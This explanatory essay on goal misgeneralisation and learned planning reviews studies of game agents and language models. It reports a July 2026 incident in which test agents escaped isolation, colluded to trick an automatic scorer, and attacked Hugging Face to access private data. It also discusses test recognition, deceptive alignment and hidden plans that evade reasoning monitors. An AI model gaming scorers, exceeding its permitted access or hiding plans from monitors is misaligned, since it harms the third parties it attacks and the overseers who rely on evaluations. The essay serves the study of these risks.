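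More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to train out a wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues it everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible score, it may produce this agent. If the wrong goal then lowers the score by more than 0.8 in 90% of the levels the agent meets after training, its average loss is more than 0.72.

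They propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. An adversary looks for levels where the gap is largest. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner, and a good average score no longer masks the agent's loss of 0.8. The team proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will do well on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The proof assumes that developers can train on the revealing levels and that the reward is correct there. Both conditions are hard to meet for a system that works in the real world.

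In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether the goals agents carry into new situations are predictable. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then gave every agent a choice between the objects in each of 276 pairs, many of which it had never seen.

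They tried to summarise each agent's choices by giving every object a single score. The chance of choosing object A over object B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If three objects scored 2, 1 and 0, the agent would choose the first over the second 73% of the time and over the third 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the others. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent.

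Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agent valued that feature more and was slower to value anything new about the second object. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the sequence of training tasks alone, using a model with only a few variables. This suggests that a network's goal could also be estimated from its training history, though so far this has only worked in toy mazes.

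Predicting which feature an agent will follow is harder. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour. But Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and when they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour and chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Competence without a plan

None of these experiments shows that the agents plan. An agent could get through CoinRun with rules such as "jump when there is an obstacle ahead, and otherwise move right". Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires only that the network could do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, and that its behaviour there fits some other task instead, so a network can meet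 the definition without representing a goal.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal test for goal-directed behaviour. It compares how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some reward with how well it fits a "device", a fixed rule for acting. In a small grid world, the test put the probability of being goal-directed at over 99.9% for an agent that headed for the wrong square, and at about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost. But the test uses only the path, so an agent with a collection of good reflexes could pass as easily as one that plans.

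Some evidence suggests that the CoinRun agent has no single goal. Its network has two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the end wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference. When researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, leaving the place its critic rated highest. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

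Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state didn't represent the coin. They wanted the agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations, but with methods that relied on its internal state, it asked only after making a mistake. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, collected displaced coins slightly more often than an agent blind to them would have, so the two agents may have learned different things. But if a network doesn't represent the coin, no adjustment to its goals will make it collect coins.

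*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner scores outcomes in a biased way, improving its predictions can increase goal misgeneralisation, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Different goals can produce identical behaviour. Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of four squares, and the game ends when it reaches a coin or the right-hand end. One reward function gives 10 points for the coin and subtracts 1 for every step. The other ignores the coin, gives 1 point for every step right and subtracts 2 for every step left.

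| Level and route | Coin reward | Rightward reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin on square 4, start on square 1: right three times | 7 | 3 |
| Coin on square 1, start on square 2: left once | 9 | −2 |
| Coin on square 1, start on square 2: right twice | −2 | 2 |

If the coin is always on square 4, the best policy under both rewards is to step right from every square, so even a million games wouldn't show which reward the agent had learned to pursue. Moving the coin to square 1 would show it, because the best policies then differ. A third reward function, with 20 points for the coin and 2 off for every step, would lead to the same choices as the coin reward in any level, so no experiment on behaviour could tell those two apart, and there would be no need to.

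Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) relates it to planning. Planning finds a policy given an environment and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal given an environment and a policy. Finding the right goal therefore depends on having the right environment, and in particular on knowing what the agent believes about it. A mouse that runs to the top right corner may be aiming for the corner, or for cheese that it expects to find there. If the corner turns out to be empty, the mouse has a reason to look elsewhere only if it wanted the cheese.

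*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work arguing that experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The agent must see its whole environment, pursue its goal perfectly and carry it over perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. An agent that never reaches a coin in a game may still be trying to reach it. An agent may also behave well during a test because good behaviour serves some other goal, as in deceptive alignment.

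A system that recognises a test can make the result misleading, even if it has no hidden goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, an interpretability researcher says that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on the company's tests for misaligned behaviour. The model was much better than its predecessors at noticing tests, so the score wasn't reliable evidence of how it would behave outside them.

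Internal evidence can help with some of this. In the corridor, researchers could find where the network stores the coin's position, change the stored position and see whether the agent turns round. In a game, it is simpler to move the coin itself. Changing the stored position would be more useful for a system whose goal would only show in situations that are dangerous, expensive to stage or easy to recognise as tests. Arghal and colleagues argue for combining internal and behavioural evidence, and they used probes to look for plans in a language model moving through a grid.

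However, finding that a network represents something isn't enough to reveal its goal. A network might track the coin to collect it or to avoid it.

### A maze agent trained to find cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters that takes an image of the maze as input. In training, the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner instead.

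The team first tried to predict which way the agent would go in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent's choice evidently depended on the layout of the maze, although much of it remained unpredictable.

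The cheese attracted the agent more when it was close in a straight line, even after the team allowed for how many steps away it was. An agent that reacts to cheese it sees nearby would behave this way, but straight-line distance shouldn't matter to a planner that chooses routes by their length, since cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away.

Mini and colleagues looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze, and identified 11 by eye that were active where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced their values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affected the agent mainly through the cheese's position, but not entirely, since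 the move sometimes changed even when the position was the same.

The team then tried to redirect the agent by setting a single value in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5 at a chosen spot. Although this changed only one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer the agent to spots far from its usual route to the top right corner, and the agent was also more likely to ignore real cheese placed there.

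To measure their control, the researchers calculated the typical probability that the agent would take each correct step towards a chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had these probabilities, editing all 11 instead of just channel 55 would roughly double the agent's chance of following a ten-step path without error, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

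The researchers could also make the agent less attracted to the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, took the difference between the two sets of activations, and subtracted it from the network's activations while the agent was choosing its move. The agent then often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference instead didn't increase its attraction to cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the top right corner made the agent more attracted to that corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Adding the corner pattern while subtracting the cheese pattern produced both effects at once.

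So the agent has at least two goals, and which one prevails depends on the maze. Its representation of the cheese is spread over several channels and probably other components. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, expects trained agents in general to have a set of influences that different situations activate. The findings are close to this view and don't fit well with a mesa-optimiser that scores every option by one objective. The experiments also don't establish that the network plans, because they concern where it represents the cheese and not how it finds a route.

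### Replacing the target of a search

The cheese edit is a small version of a more ambitious idea. In the essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that developers could find the search process inside a capable system and give it a new target. He assumes that the system has an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can work towards many targets. Developers would locate both and point the search at the concept. Inner alignment would no longer be a problem, because they would have set the mesa-objective themselves.

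Wentworth accepts that the method still requires choosing a good target, and he wouldn't trust it with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also thinks the procedure would probably have to be repeated during training, before a badly aimed search became capable. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that even if the system has a concept of what people care about, that concept may be very fuzzy.

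Comments on the essay focused on whether a search can be separated from its goal. One commenter thought a system might compare ten plans, or a million, but that most of the work would be in generating them. For example, a system might propose ten ways to increase a shop's sales and pick the best. If developers changed the scoring rule to customers' welfare, the system would still propose ten sales plans and pick the one least harmful to customers.

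Wentworth replied that a general search would generate its own shortcuts for each new goal. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the destination, which is a useful guide for any destination. Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search could in principle aim to keep as many pawns as possible, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are designed for winning and would be nearly useless for that goal. Training rewards efficiency, so the commenter expected it to favour specialised systems like this. Wentworth's side answered that such a specialised system wouldn't be general enough to pose the greatest danger.

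The game-playing networks suggest that the sceptics are right about narrow systems. The proposal would work on the cheese-maze agent only if the agent had one route-finding process that read its destination from one place. The team found a destination they could edit, but the edit leaves in place other cheese circuits and a separate attraction to the corner.

The Sokoban network much more plausibly runs a search process, and it starts its routes at boxes and targets. The interventions described earlier changed those routes. If researchers instead edited the channels that hold the targets' positions, the network might well plan routes to the new squares, but this would only move a target. To make the network do something different in kind, such as gathering the boxes in the middle of the room, they would need to find a separate, replaceable standard of success. The network doesn't appear to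 have one, because its encoder and kernels are built around pushing boxes onto targets.

For researchers to give Leela a different goal, the network would need to judge future positions by a standard they could replace. Nobody has found such a standard, and some of Leela's look-ahead machinery seems specific to particular kinds of win, since the attention head L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate. Steering the network away from safe moves changed its play, but this altered one influence on its choice of move and did not give its search a new goal.

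These networks were trained on only one task, so training did not favour keeping the goal separate from the method. A system that has to pursue whatever goal appears in its instructions would benefit from that separation, so Wentworth's second assumption is more plausible there.

### Planted goals and the missing case

Researchers can more easily test methods for finding a model's goal when they already know what the goal is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and had teams audit it. Such an exercise can show whether auditors can find a planted goal, but not how often ordinary training produces hidden goals. A planted goal may also be tidier, and so easier to find, than one that arises by accident.

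The most direct evidence for the worry about mesa-optimisers would be a network that had learned to plan and had acquired a wrong goal without anyone planting it, and in which researchers could see the plans serving that goal. There doesn't seem to be a published example, although a less prominent paper may contain one. The cheese-maze agent comes closest. Training gave it a goal that diverged from the intended one, and researchers partly located that goal inside the network, but the agent hasn't been shown to plan. The Sokoban agent studied by Taufeeque and colleagues does plan, but its goal is roughly the right one. They describe interpretability as a crucial tool for finding and fixing misaligned goals, but there was very little misalignment to fix in this agent.

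Researchers could try to create the missing case, a planner that pursues the wrong goal, with existing methods. They might train a Sokoban agent only on levels where every target is next to the top wall, then move the targets elsewhere. If the agent still pushed boxes to the top wall, and its path channels showed routes leading there before it moved, they would have such a planner. The researchers would have arranged the ambiguity, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, but the agent would have acquired the goal through training. However, the agent might push the boxes onto the real targets instead, since those are clearly marked on the board.

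## Do language models plan, and toward what?

A language model with tools can write software and work on other people's computers for days, so a learned planner with the wrong goal would matter much more in a language model than in a game-playing network. Researchers have found plans inside some language models, but most of those found so far reach only a few words ahead. Language models also write much longer plans in text that people can read. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents planned and carried out a real attack on a company's servers.

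### Where the planning happens

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token in a forward pass, a single run through its layers. If it plans within a pass, the plan exists only as activations, so people can find it only by examining those activations.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might list three ways to repair a program, predict which will work and choose one. It does this over hundreds or thousands of forward passes, using the text it has written as its memory.

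An agent program calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools. Some of these programs do the search themselves. For example, a loop could prompt a model for ten plans, have it estimate the cost of each, and carry out the cheapest. The developer wrote this search and chose its criterion, so the program is an optimiser but not a mesa-optimiser, like Leela's hand-written search. Other agent programs only pass the model's commands to a computer and return the results, so whether plans are compared depends on the model.

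A search inside a forward pass would be closest to what Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, but language models most clearly generate options, weigh them and choose between them in written reasoning. If training taught a model to do this, the model is a reasonable candidate for a mesa-optimiser, even though part of its search takes place in text. It is harder to say whether it has a mesa-objective, because the standard it uses to compare options often comes from the prompt. If a user asks for the cheapest train and the model compares fares, the user supplied the objective. The inner alignment worry applies if the model's weights encode a different objective, such as picking whichever train the user will be most pleased to hear about.

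### A rhyme chosen before its line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to write sensible words and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, but they found evidence that it planned the rhyme in advance.

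A language model's neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. The team trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the neurons' effects with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable word or idea. They could then trace which features strengthened which others on the way to the model's output. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and they later helped to produce "rabbit".

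To test this, the team suppressed both features and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried the change at each position, and it affected the final word only when made at the line break. When they let the model redo the whole line, it wrote a different sentence leading to the new word. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words just before the end to ones that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

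So Haiku can hold a future word in its activations and write towards it. This plan is less detailed than the Sokoban network's, because it contains an end point but no one has shown that it contains the steps in between. Two candidate words were active at once, which is a little like search, but the team didn't report any process that scores complete lines and picks the best.

The explanation is also specific to each prompt, because the tracing method takes the model's attention patterns as given and adds correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and both differ from prompt to prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the rest or the model doesn't always plan. Across all the behaviours they studied, the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts.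 The 70% figure measures how well they could impose a plan, so it can't be used to estimate how often Haiku makes one.

### How common are hidden plans?

To compare models, we need a definition of planning that requires more evidence than a probe alone can provide. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a language model plans only if it represents a later word and this representation causes it to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" next even without that representation, so this doesn't count as planning.

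Their simplest test needs a plan only two words long. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it should have. Switching off the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, strengthening those features fivefold made "an" much more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

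Couplets require a longer plan, and the results for them were weaker. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom shaped the line to lead to it. In prose, Hanna and Ameisen got some models to prepare for a chosen word by steering them towards it, and this worked better in larger models.

Other studies have looked for the rhyme at the line break, where Haiku stored it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of open models and found information about the coming rhyme at that position in the largest model of each family. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the probes had found rhyme information in both.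 Those two models continued to rely on the last word of the first line instead. The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90%, but the contrast with the other models is large.

The clearest negative result is in *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), which tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a new rhyme word's feature at the line break made the model start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, so he could have missed a feature that represents a plan in some other way. But he also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that rhymed differently, which avoids this problem. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing.

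| Model | Parameters | Did changing the line break change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Usually, in a sample of 25 poems |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | Up to 63% of the time |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | Hardly ever |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | Hardly ever |
| Jacopin's four models | 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Hardly ever |

Jacopin thinks his result limits how far the Haiku finding generalises but doesn't refute it. Size evidently isn't the whole explanation, since the smaller Gemma model showed the effect and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not. Even a single model may be inconsistent. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the kind of poem that Haiku had planned. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the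 next.

A more positive study, *What's the plan?* (2026), reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both in rhyming and in answering questions. According to Ma and Rui, its interventions mostly worked at the last word of the first line, not at the line break. This partly reconciles the results. Steering at that word could have much the same effect as changing how the first line ended, and a model can respond to that without having already picked its own final word. The response counts as planning if the words leading up to the rhyme also change, and *What's the plan?* includes such words in its definition.

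These plans are all short. The rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing common words would. Models seem to prepare for a distant word when the task requires it, but not routinely. However, the studies cover fairly small or older models, and simple planning increased with size in the Qwen family, so the largest current models may well plan further ahead.

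### A language model in a grid world

We can learn little from a few tokens of poetry about how a model pursues a goal through a series of actions. Arghal and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the maze and Sokoban ones, in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through small grids to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and wrote out its reasoning before each move.

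The model usually went the right way, but made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. When a locked door blocked the path, it always fetched the key first. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. That 75% is less striking because only about 3% of moves in those grids were non-optimal, and roughly half of all possible moves in an open grid bring the agent closer to any given square. In a different grid, with two equally short paths to the goal and a key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

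Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instructions. This is a small example of something the user never asked for influencing behaviour, but it isn't good evidence of a second goal, because a mild habit of moving towards keys would produce the same figures.

The team then tried to read a map of the grid from the model's activations. Before the model started reasoning, a small neural network probe correctly identified about 75% of the squares. On grids of one size, it scored 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right places but often got the walls wrong. After the model finished reasoning, accuracy fell to about 60%.

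A separate decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model's reasoning, and 66.5% using those from after. For longer sequences, activations from before the reasoning became more informative. The decoder got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing among four directions. But a path to a goal mostly uses two directions, and guessing between the right two would get five moves right about 3% of the time. So the evidence of a plan is faint. The first-move improvement after reasoning may also come partly from the text, since the model may already have written down which way it will go.

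Nobody has yet shown whether the model uses these decoded plans. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was on a different square. Patching one layer at a time had no effect at the tokens from which they had decoded the maps and plans. The model's moves changed only when they patched all the layers together, and only at the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the answer. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about an internal plan. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open challenge. In Sokoban, by comparison, researchers could use the arrows found by a 160-parameter probe to redirect the agent.

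### What readable reasoning changes

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out in one pass. In Leela's network, Cruz found only faint traces of the player's fourth turn. A project that lasts several days needs far more steps than that, so a model will probably write many of them down, which gives people a chance to read them. This weakens the argument about deceptive alignment, because a deceptive planner would have to keep its real reasons out of the text while still using the text to think.

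Hanna and Ameisen study hidden planning partly because it could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its reasoning. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is harmless, and the hidden plans found so far are about that long. The concern would grow if larger models could fit much longer plans into their activations or spread them over many tokens of innocent-looking text.

Written reasoning may also be inaccurate without any intention to deceive. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found that one set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after answering, but the researchers found similar mismatches in reasoning written before an answer. A monitor can learn a lot from the text, provided it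 doesn't treat the text as a full record of the computation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack shows what long-running agents can plan in text. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such organisation.

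OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began working together on ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed private data there. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems lasted longer.

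METR judged, partly from the agents' written reasoning, that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and were less interested in stealing answers. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. An AI system did this sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it closely.

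The agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the proof. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed with a false solution they had found within hours. They therefore planned for a scorer they had partly imagined after reading a paper about the test.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A few refused to take part or limited what they did, but ethical objections rarely made a difference. METR found no agent that tried to tell a human, but it also found few signs that the agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

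The agents also made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and without that text the investigators would have found it much harder to guess their motives. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning text, so they may have learned to write it without guarding against a scorer reading it. If so, the text is useful to investigators partly because of a choice that developers could reverse.

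### A learned goal, a habit or the task itself?

Most of the agents' stated aims lead back to the test, so the agents may just have been following their instructions too literally. They were told to retrieve a piece of data, and when the intended way didn't work, they looked for another. On this account, their objective came from the prompt, and they gave too little weight to limits that a person would have taken for granted. But some agents wrote that they had permission to attack only the target server, so they had noticed that limit.

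Another possibility is reward hacking, which means earning a high score through flaws in the measure of success, without doing what the measure was supposed to encourage. Training with automatic scorers could have reinforced many such habits, and an impossible task might trigger them. The agents' preoccupation with the scorer fits this well. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so training had some opportunity to reinforce the cooperation. However, "reward hacking" describes what the agents did better than it explains why, because either a collection of habits or a planner whose goal is to pass tests could produce it.

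That planner would be a mesa-optimiser with a learned goal. The case for it is that the agents kept going for days, devised strategies for a situation they had probably never met in this form, and divided the work between them. But some agents took part in experiments that risked or ended their own chances to get information for the others, which is odd if each agent's goal was to pass its own test. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers". Each agent's goal could have covered the scores of all the agents, but if we adjust the supposed goal after every surprise, it stops explaining anything.

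The attack alone can't settle the matter, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an agent is given an impossible task and scores 0 if it reports that the task is impossible, or 1 if it cheats.

| Situation | Follows instructions literally | Aims for the score | Has a habit of fooling familiar scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told only to pass, familiar scorer | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
| Told to report impossible tasks, familiar scorer | Reports | Cheats | Cheats |
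| Told to report impossible tasks, unfamiliar scorer | Reports | Cheats if it can work out how | Probably reports |

All three agents behave the same way in the top row, the one most like the July test. To tell them apart, researchers would need results from the other rows, which they could get only by running the model themselves. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has since called for outside investigators to be able to run the models and analyse the training data after serious incidents.

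Even the full set of experiments might mislead, since an agent that aims for the score might recognise the test and report honestly because it expects this to count in its favour. The agents in July had read about their test and planned around the scorer they expected. The July incident is strong evidence that current systems can plan at length towards results nobody wanted and that they reason about how people will evaluate them, which bears on some of the six premises in the argument for loss of control. It is much weaker evidence that training gave the agents a lasting goal of their own.

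### Can researchers use the methods from the games?

Researchers studying the Sokoban network inspected 96 channels by hand. GPT-OSS-20B has roughly 15,000 times as many parameters as that network, and it isn't among the largest language models. Lindsey and colleagues needed 30 million features to study Haiku, and even then they could usually explain only one prompt at a time.

The match between the game board and the Sokoban network's memory has no obvious counterpart in language, because a plan to persuade a customer or repair a program doesn't take place on a grid. Even when Arghal and colleagues gave their model a grid, the map wasn't laid out neatly in its activations, and a linear probe could hardly find it.

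Goals are also harder to describe in language models. Bush and colleagues needed only five labels for each square, but a language model's plan might concern anything it can write about, and nobody can list every possible label in advance. There is also no single reward to compare a suspected goal with. Developers train a language model to predict text and then typically train it further on many tasks and human preferences, so a goal that looks wrong by one of these standards may have been rewarded under another.

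The usual reply is that the methods should transfer, even though nobody expects to find box-pushing kernels in a language model. Researchers guess what a plan would look like, train a probe to find it, alter what the probe finds, and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. These methods have already transferred to some extent. Ma and Rui cite the chess study as part of the work that led to theirs, and they used the same two basic tools, probes and activation patching. In Gemma-3-27B, they traced most of the effect at the line break to five attention heads that carry information about the rhyme there from the previous word, much as a single head in Leela carries information back from a future square. Their results for Qwen and Llama also showed, as work on smaller networks had, that a probe can find information the network doesn't use.

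The reply is convincing for specific questions such as "which word will end this line?" It is less convincing for goals, because researchers need a guess before they can use these methods to test it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' own reasoning suggests a few guesses, such as passing the test, helping other agents or gaining access for its own sake. Someone with access to the model could look for features that correspond to each, weaken them one at a time, and check in a sealed copy of the test whether the agents stop pursuing the attack. Auditors have searched for a goal that researchers had planted in a language model, but here nobody would know the right answer beforehand. Researchers would also have to show that the feature they found controls what the agent does, since Leela can work out a winning sacrifice and then play a different move.
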